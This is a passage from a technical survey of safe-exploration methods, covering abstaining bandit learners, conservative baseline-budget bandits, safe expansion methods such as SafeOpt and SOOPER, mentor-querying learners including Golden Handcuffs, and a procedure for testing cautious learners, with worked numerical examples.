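The optimistic approach works well when gaps are bounded. The second method chooses k, the number of neighbours, from the data and uses fewer where inputs are sparse. For Cauchy inputs in one dimension, its guarantee is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even if the two best actions are often almost equally good. A lower bound in the same paper matches this rate. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee for the same inputs is of order T/ln T with their standard ball and T^(3/4) with the larger one, so part of the difference comes from their choice of radius rather than from caution.

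Zhao and colleagues explain that they need the limit on gaps because the gap could otherwise grow as inputs become rarer. Each wrong choice in the tail would then lose a great deal, and the learner would have few nearby observations to correct it. Liaw and Plaut designed their algorithm for that situation. But if a designer can ensure that gaps are bounded, the nearest-neighbour method has the better guarantee and does not refuse distant inputs.

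### The simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran their algorithm on artificial one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 rounds, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. In the four scenarios they tested, the inputs were either normal with variance 5 or standard Cauchy, and the mean reward for committing was either 1 everywhere, so that the existing policy worked perfectly on unfamiliar inputs, or 1 − |x|, so that the policy did steadily worse as |x| grew.

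The experiments compared the algorithm with two fixed policies, always committing and always abstaining, and with Lipschitz UCB1, which is Slivkins's grid method with UCB1 at each grid point. Each method ran with ten random seeds. The table shows the experimental results for the two learning methods and, for the two fixed policies, the expected regret over 500,000 rounds, calculated directly from the distributions.

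| Inputs | Reward for committing | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Liaw and Plaut's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | did well | did well |
| Cauchy | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | did well | did well |
| Normal | 1 − \|x\| | 480,000 | 88,000 | did well | did well |
| Cauchy | 1 − \|x\| | infinite | 140,000 | failed badly | did well |

When the reward is 1 everywhere, a learner loses nothing by exploring recklessly. With normally distributed inputs and a falling reward, committing can be harmful, but inputs more than about 10 from the origin are so rare that Lipschitz UCB1 loses little by trying them.

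Lipschitz UCB1 failed only when committing far from the origin was disastrous and distant inputs occurred. It has to try both actions at each grid point, however distant, and with Cauchy inputs a first trial can lose hundreds of thousands in reward. Liaw and Plaut's learner abstained on the distant inputs and still learned where to commit near the origin.

The simulations therefore support the theory on its main point, but Liaw and Plaut present them as an illustration, not a rigorous test. They had planned to include another risk-sensitive algorithm but found none that allowed a fair comparison. A version of Lipschitz UCB1 that abstained outside the same ball would have shown how much of the advantage came from the ball alone.

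They also tracked the learner over a single horizon of 500,000 rounds with the falling reward. The number of certified cubes rose quickly and then levelled off, and the rate of abstention settled. Liaw and Plaut link the settled rate to how often inputs fall outside the trusted region, but with normal inputs the expected number outside the ball is only 0.002 over the whole run. Nearly all of those abstentions must therefore have come from cubes inside the ball that the learner had tried and certified as harmful.

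## Exploring on a budget earned by a safe baseline

Liaw and Plaut's learner needs a measure of how far each input lies from familiar ones. A designer without such a measure may still have a baseline, an existing policy with a known and acceptable average reward. The learner can follow the baseline most of the time and use part of the reward it earns to offset losses from experiments. Wu and colleagues call problems of this kind conservative bandits. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point.

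### The condition

Let μ₀ be the baseline's mean reward per round, and let α be the fraction of it that the designer is willing to give up. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

total mean reward of the actions taken so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

The learner's budget is the left side minus the right side. Each round on the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, and each round on an action with a mean reward below (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

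Suppose the baseline yields 0.6 per round and the learner must keep 90 per cent of that. The required total rises by 0.54 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.06 to the budget. A hundred baseline rounds add 6, enough for 11 trials that yield 0. The learner doesn't know what a trial will yield, so it must assume the worst before each one. If a trial can lose 1,000, the learner first needs a budget of 1,000.54, which takes about 16,700 baseline rounds to build.

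| Worst mean reward of a trial | Baseline rounds per trial, keeping 90% | Baseline rounds per trial, keeping 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 |
| −1 | 26 | 266 |
| −10 | 176 | 1,766 |
| −1,000 | 16,676 | 166,766 |
| no limit | never enough | never enough |

With no limit on the loss, the learner never explores. It needs a limit from another source, such as the smoothness condition behind Liaw and Plaut's trusted region. Under that condition with L = 1, the mean loss at a distance of 10 is at most 10, so the learner would have enough budget for a trial there after 176 baseline rounds.

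The condition also depends on where the designer sets zero. If the baseline is to abstain for a reward of 0, it earns no surplus, because 10 per cent of 0 is 0, so the learner cannot make any first trial that might result in a loss. A percentage makes sense for revenue, which has a natural zero. For other rewards, the designer could state the allowance as an amount per round instead.

### Conservative UCB

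Wu and colleagues add a budget check to UCB. With K alternatives to the baseline and a failure probability δ, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. For each alternative, compute a confidence interval of its average reward ± √(2 ln(Kn³/δ)/n), where n is the number of times the learner has taken it. If the lower end is below 0, replace it with 0. An untried action has a lower bound of 0 and an infinite upper bound.
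2. Find the action with the highest upper bound, using μ₀ for the baseline.
3. Add up the rewards of all past rounds and the proposed one, counting each alternative at its current lower bound and the baseline at μ₀. Subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the result is at least 0, take the proposed action. Otherwise take the baseline. Then return to step 1.

The floor of 0 in step 1 comes from the assumption that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without that assumption, an untried action would have a lower bound of minus infinity, and the learner would always reject it in step 4.

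In step 3, the learner revalues its past trials as evidence accumulates. Suppose the example has one alternative with a mean of 0.7, δ is 0.01, and the alternative's observed average matches its mean. For about the first 70 trials, the alternative's lower bound is 0, so the learner counts each trial as yielding nothing, although it is earning more than the baseline would. After about 2,160 trials, the lower bound passes 0.54 and the alternative counts as adding to the budget. By then the learner has played the baseline for about 1,200 rounds, losing 0.1 in each, so the constraint adds about 120 to regret. Keeping 99 per cent of the baseline's reward instead of 90 would take about 20,500 baseline rounds and add about 2,050.

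### How much regret the constraint adds

Over T rounds, the worst-case regret of Conservative UCB is of order

√(TKℓ) + Kℓ/(αμ₀),

where ℓ grows logarithmically with T. The first term is the regret of UCB without the constraint. A simpler method, BudgetFirst, follows the baseline until its surplus can cover the largest total regret UCB might have, and then runs UCB. This multiplies the √T term by about 1/(αμ₀), or 17 in the example, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term that grows very slowly. Wu and colleagues prove that some extra regret of order K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case, even if only the final total has to meet the requirement. If the learner has to estimate μ₀ as well, only the constants in its guarantee get worse.

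The constraint holds throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. To make it hold for the expected total reward, Wu and colleagues set δ to 1/T and make α slightly smaller. Their calculation assumes that a run earns at least 0 even if a confidence bound fails, which is valid only because mean rewards cannot be negative. With unbounded losses, a few very bad runs could bring the expected total below the requirement.

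*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to actions described by lists of features, such as the topic and length of an advertisement. An action's mean reward is a weighted sum of its features. The unknown weights are the same for every action, so what the learner finds out from one action applies to others. The learner keeps a set of weights consistent with the evidence and takes the optimistic action only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights in the set. The extra regret from the constraint does not grow with T, because the learner returns to the baseline only a limited number of times. A known limit on the size of the weights and features lets the learner make its first trial without breaking the constraint.

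The constraint's measured effect on regret can be moderate. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests learners that compare two items by finding out which one a user prefers. One conservative algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, and another had 2.69 times. Always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the first conservative algorithm and 2.47 times that of the second. The second algorithm's unconstrained counterpart began at about 86 per cent of the baseline's performance and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds.

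### Constraints that must hold on every round

A constraint on the running total lets a learner build up its budget over 16,700 rounds and then lose 1,000 all at once. That may be acceptable for a company with cash reserves, but not in medicine.

The stricter version in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action the learner takes to have a mean reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. In the example, the learner could never take an action with a mean below 0.54, however much it had saved. It therefore needs evidence from other actions that an action is good enough before trying it.

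The algorithm in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) begins with a phase of pure exploration among actions already known to be safe. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the best action satisfies the constraint with a positive margin and the learner knows a lower bound on that margin. The learner uses this bound to set the length of the exploration phase.

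Even this version limits only the mean, which can stay within the limit despite a rare loss of 1,000. If a single large loss is unacceptable, the designer has to set a separate limit.

### Slack

A policy's slack is the amount by which it does better than a constraint requires. In the example, the baseline's slack is 0.06 per round. In optimisation theory, Slater's condition holds when some policy has positive slack, and the largest slack of any policy is called the Slater gap or margin. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) points out that a learner with a known safe action can estimate the available slack by taking that action for a while.

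A learner can also use slack by choosing at random between the baseline and a new policy. Zuo and Stradi study this for problems played in episodes, where the expected cost of every episode must stay within a limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline costs 8 and the new policy might cost as much as 18. The learner can follow the new policy with probability

slack / (worst cost of the new policy − cost of the baseline) = 2/10 = 0.2,

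because 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 18 = 10. If the baseline cost 9.5, this probability would fall to about 0.06. If the new policy might cost 1,000, it would be 0.002, and with no limit on the cost it would be 0. The coin toss controls only the average, so an episode in which the learner follows the new policy may still cost 18.

A learner that starts with little slack explores slowly, but it may be able to find a safer baseline. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first searches for a policy with at least half the Slater margin, keeping every episode within the limit, and then uses that policy as the baseline for the rest of the run. If the starting slack is d and the Slater margin is ρ, its regret over T episodes is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √T/d for a learner that keeps its original baseline. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, these expressions are 2,200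 and 100,000.

### Extending the safe region

SafeOpt, which explores outwards from a safe point, meets a constraint on every trial by using the slack at one setting to certify its neighbours:

1. Start with at least one setting known to meet the required standard.
2. Certify any other setting for which a certified setting's lower confidence bound, minus L times the distance between the two, still meets the standard.
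3. Among the certified settings, try one that might be the best or might allow the learner to certify more.
4. Update the confidence bounds and return to step 2.

The slack limits how far the learner can move at each step. Suppose the baseline is a dial set to 0 with a known reward of 0.6, the standard is 0.54, and the reward changes by at most 0.1 per unit on the dial. The learner can then certify every setting up to 0.6. If the baseline reward were 0.545, the first step could be at most 0.05 units. Noise slows the process further. With noise of variance 1, the learner needs about 3,800 trials at one setting to bring a lower bound with a 0.1 per cent failure probability within 0.06 of the average.

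*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to systems such as drones, whose actions affect what happens next. The learner follows only plans that would keep the drone within its limits and return it to a safe region under every model of its motion that fits the data. Among these plans, it chooses one that would reach an informative state under at least one of those models. Either the drone reaches that state and the learner takes a measurement there, or the drone ends up somewhere else, which shows that the model was wrong. With high probability, the learner stays safe and learns enough in finite time to perform almost as well as possible, without any resets. But like SafeOpt, it cannot find safe options that are reachable only through unsafe ones.

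### Handing control back to a prior policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let the learner explore within an episode until it has just enough budget left to finish safely. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy afterwards. If the total is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

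With a budget of 10, a learner that has used 4 can take an action with an estimate of 5. If it has used 7 and the estimate is 3.5, it has to hand over.

SOOPER also trains the learner in simulated episodes that end whenever the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn, which encourages it to avoid a handover when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every real episode stays within its expected cost limit and total regret is sublinear in the number of episodes. They tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout training.

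The proof assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. This is a strong assumption, since a policy that drives safely from the starting line may not be able to recover from a skid. The proof also requires a known maximum cost per step, because the pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty that is proportional to that maximum. If costs had no limit, the cautious policy would stay in control wherever the model was uncertain.

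### Losing only a constant amount to a safe policy

A learner that only has to keep 90 per cent of a baseline's reward can fall further behind as the run continues. In the example, it may be 60,000 behind after a million rounds. A designer might prefer to limit the total shortfall to a constant, however long the run lasts.

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proves that tightly limiting the loss to the baseline greatly increases the possible regret against other actions when the baseline is a single action and the learner sees only the rewards of the actions it takes. With noise of variance 1, detecting a difference of e between two mean rewards takes about 1/e² trials. If the alternative is worse by e, the learner loses about 1/e in total during these trials. A learner that may lose only B to the baseline therefore cannot reliably detect differences smaller than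 about 1/B. If the alternative is better by that amount, the learner may miss it and give up about T/B over T rounds. With a million rounds, limiting the loss to 1,000 means a possible regret of about 1,000 against the alternative, but limiting it to 10 means about 100,000. A constant limit makes regret against the alternative linear in T.

The difficulty disappears if the learner sees every action's loss after each round, because it can then study the alternatives while following the baseline. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm for this setting whose regret against any chosen baseline is at most of order (ln T)². If there is a limit on how strongly the environment reacts to the learner, the algorithm's worst-case regret against the best action is still about √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper gives the example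 of a fund manager, who can see the returns on shares the fund did not buy. In the model where abstaining carries a fixed penalty, the learner can observe the reward it would have received, which gives it a similar advantage for the action it tries.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found a way to keep regret against the baseline below a constant even when the learner sees only the result of its own action. The baseline must choose at random and give every action a probability of at least p, so following it provides information about all the actions. For losses between 0 and 1, expected regret is at most 1 against the baseline and, up to logarithmic factors, of order √T/p against the best action.

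Their algorithm mixes the baseline with an ordinary learning algorithm, which starts with a very small share of the decisions. When the estimated losses show that the baseline is doing badly enough, a new phase begins and the learning algorithm's share doubles. In phase k, the mixture can fall behind the baseline by at most 2^(k−1), and the next phase begins only after the mixture gets ahead by at least that much. By phase 4, the mixture has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and can lose at most 8 in that phase, so its total loss to the baseline is at most 1. These amounts are estimates that are correct on average.

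*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) relaxes the condition for actions with several parts, such as routes made up of roads. If the learner sees the delay on each road it uses, the baseline needs to cover every road but not every route. The paper's algorithm, DUET, has regret of order ln T against such a baseline and does not need T in advance. If the baseline leaves some roads out, keeping regret against it logarithmic can force regret of order T/ln T against the best route.

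These conditions are hard to meet when some actions are dangerous, because a baseline that gives every action a positive probability must sometimes take the dangerous ones. If one of them has an infinite expected loss, so does the baseline. Müller and colleagues note that the learner can instead consider only the actions the baseline uses. The learner's loss relative to the baseline then stays constant, but it can never discover a better action outside that set.

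## Asking a mentor instead of declining

A learner that declines an unfamiliar input usually finds out nothing about what it should have done. If it asks a mentor instead, the mentor acts, and the learner sees what a more competent policy does there. It can then take the same action in similar situations without testing the alternatives.

Asking also removes the need for a safe default. A surgical robot that cannot safely stop halfway through an operation can hand over to a surgeon. But the mentor's time is expensive, and Liaw and Plaut study abstention because providing a capable mentor may be impractical at scale. Researchers have therefore looked for learners that stay safe while asking less and less often.

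### A learner that never sees its payoffs

In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues consider a learner that plays T rounds:

1. The learner sees an input, which is a list of n numbers.
2. It either acts or queries the mentor. If it queries, it sees the mentor's action for that input, and that action takes effect.
3. The round has a payoff, which is again the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that round, but the learner never sees it.

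As before, the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. The payoffs are hidden because, in practice, people see only whether a catastrophe happened. For example, a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely does not find out how large the risk was.

In the published version of the paper, Plaut and colleagues replaced the difference between the mentor's and the learner's chances of survival with the difference between the logarithms of those chances. The logarithms still differ when both are almost certain to fail. If the mentor runs a 1 per cent risk on each of 10,000 rounds and the learner runs a 2 per cent risk, the regret is about 101.5.

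The learner can reuse the mentor's answers because of an assumption called local generalisation. Let x be the current input and x′ an earlier one. The assumption is that, at x,

|payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Suppose L is 0.01 and the mentor braked at an input 0.5 units away. If the learner brakes now, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.005 lower than if the mentor chose. The learner does not need to know L, but it must measure how far the current input is from earlier ones.

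Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designer measures distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. The two usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a distance based on size alone would wrongly treat them as similar.

### Why a few questions are not enough

Local generalisation alone does not make rare queries safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, there are problems in which the mentor always survives but the learner's chance of survival tends to zero.

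In their construction, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe in each. The other action is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Both actions are safe at every edge, so the perfectly safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. A query in one section therefore provides no information about any other.

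A learner that makes g queries can find the safe action in at most g sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time on average. A wrong guess carries an average risk of L/(4f). If there are twice as many sections as queries, at least half the sections remain unqueried, and the total risk is at least about

T × 1/2 × 1/2 × L/(8g) = LT/(32g).

With L = 1 and a million rounds, 1,000 queries leave a total risk of about 31 and a survival chance of about 3 × 10^(−14). The chance rises to about 4 per cent with 10,000 queries and about 73 per cent with 100,000. Survival is so unlikely with 1,000 queries because the learner makes about 250,000 wrong guesses, even though the worst of them carries a risk of only 1 in 4,000.

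### Policies that are simple enough to learn

In that construction, the mentor's policy can combine answers in any way. If the learner knows that the policy belongs to a simpler class, an answer in one place can reveal the right action elsewhere. Two standard measures of a class's complexity apply when there are two possible actions.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a policy class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of policies of the form "brake if the speed is above some threshold" has VC dimension 1, because for any single speed some policies brake and others don't, but for two different speeds no policy brakes at the lower one and not at the higher one.

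The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any deterministic learner while keeping all the answers consistent with some policy in the class. The opponent picks each input after seeing how the learner has done so far. The dimension is infinite for thresholds that can be any number in an interval, because the opponent can keep asking about the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still lie and declare each prediction wrong.

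Plaut and colleagues' positive result holds for any inputs if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are smooth, meaning that no small set of inputs is ever much more likely than it is under some fixed distribution. Smoothness prevents the opponent from choosing inputs from an ever narrower range.

### When to ask and when to act

In their later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues give a general form of the algorithm. It starts with any good method for predicting the mentor's answers, such as one that gives each policy in the class a weight and lowers the weight when the policy is wrong. The designer also chooses a distance ε and an expected number of random queries, k. On each round, the learner proceeds as follows:

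1. Predict the mentor's action for the current input.
2. Look through the stored inputs at which the mentor took that same action, and find the nearest.
3. If none is within ε, query the mentor, let the mentor's action take effect, and store the input with the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the predicted action.
5. With probability k/T, also obtain the mentor's answer for this input and use it to improve the predictions.

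The random queries in step 5 limit how often the learner is wrong, and the queries in step 3 limit how much risk each mistake adds. When the learner acts on a wrong prediction, the mentor has taken the same action at an input within ε of the current one. By local generalisation, the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk.

If the class has Littlestone dimension d, a method that sees every answer can keep its mistakes to at most d. With answers on only about k of the T rounds, the bound on expected mistakes is dT/k. The total added risk is then at most

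(dT/k) × Lε.

Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). If each input is a single number (n = 1) and the run lasts a million rounds (T = 1,000,000), the learner queries the mentor at random on about 3.2 per cent of rounds and also asks whenever the nearest precedent is more than 0.001 away. With d = L = 1, it makes at most 32 mistakes on average. Each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.032.

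Queries about unfamiliar inputs are also limited. If the prediction was right, the newly stored input is more than ε from every earlier one with the same action, and only about 1,000 such inputs per action fit between 0 and 1. If the prediction was wrong, the query counts among the 32 mistakes. The learner therefore makes at most about 33,700 queries in total, or 3.4 per cent of rounds.

As T grows, both the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the learner queries the mentor go to zero. This is consistent with the negative result because, in that setting, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows with T.

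The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of values in each input, n, grows. With d = L = 1, the bound on added risk and the share of rounds with random queries are both T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, this is 0.03 for n = 1, 0.10 for n = 2, 0.32 for n = 5 and 0.53 for n = 10.

Because the learner never uses payoffs, the same run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the local generalisation condition. The designer therefore doesn't have to specify which outcomes count as catastrophic. However, some condition of this kind is necessary. If every action other than the mentor's were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues show it cannot generally do, even when the VC dimension is finite and inputs are smooth.

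Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. When it relies on VC dimension, it works from a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. The standard bound on the list's length is (41T)^d, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for d = 2 and T = 1 million rounds. The algorithm also needs perfect distance measurements, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

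### Actions with irreversible consequences

In the later paper, actions can also change the situation, sometimes irreversibly, and the learner never gets a reset. The mentor and the learner start from the same state and then follow their own paths. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, so a learner that falls into a trap the mentor avoids keeps adding to its regret.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

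- **From seeing every answer to querying at random.** If a prediction method has regret of at most R over k rounds with every answer visible, the version that queries on about k of T rounds has regret of at most (T/k) × R.
- **From predicting the mentor to avoiding catastrophe.** Asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the added risk to Lε per mistake.
- **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** If an algorithm's total added risk is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) × R.

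An earlier version of the paper, *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), presented the third reduction as its main result. The guarantee has to hold for every suitable payoff function, including ones that make inaction dangerous, so the learner has to stay close to what the mentor would do. It can't meet the guarantee by staying switched off and earning nothing.

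For the algorithm above, Plaut and colleagues assume that borrowing the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance. A mistake therefore diverts the learner from the mentor's path with probability at most Lε. In the example with a million rounds, the chance of ever being diverted is at most 0.032. A diverted learner may lose up to 1 on every remaining round, so the expected regret is at most about 32,000. That is only 0.03 per round, but the learner may still have a 3 per cent chance of losing almost everything.

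For inputs that are single numbers, regret grows as T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. Plaut and colleagues point out that earlier work by Ortner and Ryabko had the same exponent for every n, but assumed that the learner could always recover. A mentor can therefore replace that assumption without worsening the exponent, though regret is then measured against the mentor instead of the best possible policy.

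### Asking when hypotheses disagree

A Bayesian learner can decide when to ask without measuring distances. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives.

Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. The mentor never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of taking the best action in every state. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still considers plausible gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action must be safe and the learner takes it; otherwise, it lets the mentor choose.

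This learner can eventually do much better than its mentor. A mentor who picks at random among safe actions may earn little, but the learner finds out which actions are safe and then chooses the best of them. If H is roughly the number of future rounds that matter to the learner, regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of queries is of order H^(1/4). When H is a million, that gives regret of about 32,000 and about 32 queries. The regret bound also contains a factor of about N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses it is uninformative until H reaches roughly a trillion.

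*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses and environments in which the same state never recurs. The learner collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β, for example 0.95, and plans for the worst case among them. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers if the sampled mentor would earn more in the sampled world than the plan's worst-case reward plus a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

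Over time, the learner does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The argument runs as follows:

1. Choose any event, such as a particular kind of accident. Consider a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.
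2. Until the event happens, this model predicts exactly what the true one does. No evidence can therefore change the ratio of their probabilities.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the learner keeps this model in its worst-case set.
4. Any plan that would cause the event immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as the learner's models are rich enough to detect it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/q, where q is the initial probability of the model in step 1. If q is one in 100,000, keeping the failure probability below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999.

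### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves similar caution without a separate worst-case calculation. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is now the size of an imagined loss, not a Lipschitz constant. Once the learner has been receiving good rewards, a new plan offers little possible gain and, under its prior, a large possible loss.

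Suppose L is 1,000 and a familiar plan earns 0.9 per round. A new plan would earn 1, but the learner gives it a probability p of leading to a reward of −1,000 in every round forever. The new plan's expected reward is 1 − 1,001p per round, so the learner rejects it unless p is below about 1 in 10,000.

A mentor takes over for a step when even the best available plan has a predicted value of −1 or lower. In the example, this happens once the chance of permanent disaster reaches about 0.2 per cent, even if the reward would otherwise be 1.

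The learner also follows mentors at random times to learn from them. On step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it starts following a randomly chosen mentor and continues for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward relative to one a step earlier. The share of time spent this way falls to zero, but slowly. By these formulas, with γ = 0.99, a mentor controls about 70 per cent of steps around step one million and about 4 per cent around step one trillion.

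Ebtekar and Cohen describe the learner's regret as of order T^(2/3+e) for any e > 0. More precisely, the number of steps on which the learner's prospects are worse than the best mentor's by at least a fixed amount grows more slowly than T^(2/3+e). They also bound the sum of the squared differences in prospects by order T^(2/3) × ln T. The sum of the unsquared differences could therefore be as large as about T^(5/6), ignoring logarithms.

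All these comparisons start from the situation the learner has already reached, so they don't account for any trap it has fallen into. The safety theorem provides the protection against traps.

That theorem concerns events that a computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program is K bits long and L is at least 2^(K+C), for a fixed constant C, the learner's own planning never triggers the event before a mentor has done so. The prior includes worlds that behave normally until the event first happens and then give a reward of −L forever. These worlds have a probability of roughly 2^(−K), which is higher for simpler events because their programs are shorter. Multiplying this probability by L gives an expected loss large enough that the learner asks a mentor.

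Each extra bit of K + C doubles the required L. If K + C is 30, L must be about a billion, and if it is 100, L must be about 10³⁰. A larger L also makes the learner less likely to do anything new. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors must cause that event at least 36 times before the learner's own planning can cause it.

The method treats good and bad novelties alike, so the learner might never achieve anything that its mentors could not. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the learner might build a successor without the same restraint, which the mentor might be unable to stop. Their learner is not computable, because its prior covers every computable environment. Its rule for asking is simpler than that of Cohen and Hutter's learner, and unlike Cohen and Hutter, they give a rate at which the learner catches up with its mentors. Neither paper offers a practical algorithm.

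### When the mentor is absent, slow or wrong

All four methods use bounded rewards, so none of them accounts for how large a catastrophic loss could be. If a catastrophe loses D, a designer can multiply D by the added risk to get the added expected loss. For an added risk of 0.032 and a loss of a million, this is 32,000. The methods differ mainly in what they require of the learner and the mentor.

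| Method | What the learner needs | What the mentor must do | Can the learner surpass the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | a distance between inputs and a learnable class of policies | follow a fixed policy in that class | no guarantee |
| Kosoy | a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally | yes, it approaches the best policy |
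| Cohen and Hutter | a prior that includes the truth, and vast computing power | avoid the feared event | yes, in some environments |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | a prior over all computable environments | avoid the feared event, for every mentor | yes, where mentors have set a precedent |

If the mentor is absent when the learner needs help, none of these guarantees applies. A designer could let the learner abstain instead if a safe default exists, but the learner would then have no new answer to store. Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors can also be trusted programs, which are easier to keep available than people and could simply shut the system down.

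All four models assume that the mentor responds immediately, which is a problem when the mentor is slow. If a distracted driver takes five seconds to respond, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. When waiting is dangerous, the learner has to ask before it reaches the unfamiliar situation, so it has to predict where it is going.

The consequences of a bad mentor depend on the method. Plaut and colleagues' learner is designed only to match its mentor, so its guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. They suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

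With Golden Handcuffs, the learner approaches the performance of its best mentor but is only as safe as its least careful one. The learner is guaranteed not to cause an event before a mentor does, but this guarantee no longer helps once any mentor has caused that event. Even a careful mentor may struggle after taking over, because the learner or another mentor may have created a situation that this mentor would never have entered.

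The mentor does not have to recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to spot a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never carry out such a complicated sequence themselves. A supervisor who only vetoes bad actions would miss it, but a learner that asks what the mentor would do, or avoids what no mentor has done, can still be safe.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies learners that correct an expert's answers. Such a learner needs evidence besides the answers. Plaut and colleagues' learner never sees its payoffs, so it has no such evidence and cannot tell good advice from bad.

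## Testing a cautious learner and recognising its failures

A cautious learner can fail by acting when it should have declined, or by declining when it could have acted safely. Acting wrongly produces a loss that the designer can see, but declining wrongly leaves no evidence, because the learner never sees the reward it gave up. A tester therefore needs simulated problems in which the true reward of every choice is known.

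### A test procedure

For a learner that may abstain for a reward of 0, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Before running anything, fix the number of rounds planned for real use and the largest tolerable loss on a single round.
2. Simulate inputs with light and heavy tails, and an existing policy that either works or fails on unfamiliar inputs. Liaw and Plaut simulated all four combinations. Then break each assumption of the method in turn.
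3. Run the learner alongside three fixed policies: always commit, always abstain, and commit everywhere inside the trusted region but nowhere else.
4. Record the regret, the worst single loss, the abstention rate inside and outside the trusted region, and the number of cubes and inputs certified harmful.
5. Repeat with many random seeds and report the worst run as well as the average.

The third fixed policy shows how much of the learner's success comes from learning and how much from the boundary alone. Always abstaining earns exactly 0, so it can also be used as a check after deployment, when nobody can calculate regret. If the learner's total reward is clearly negative, it would have done better to abstain on every round.

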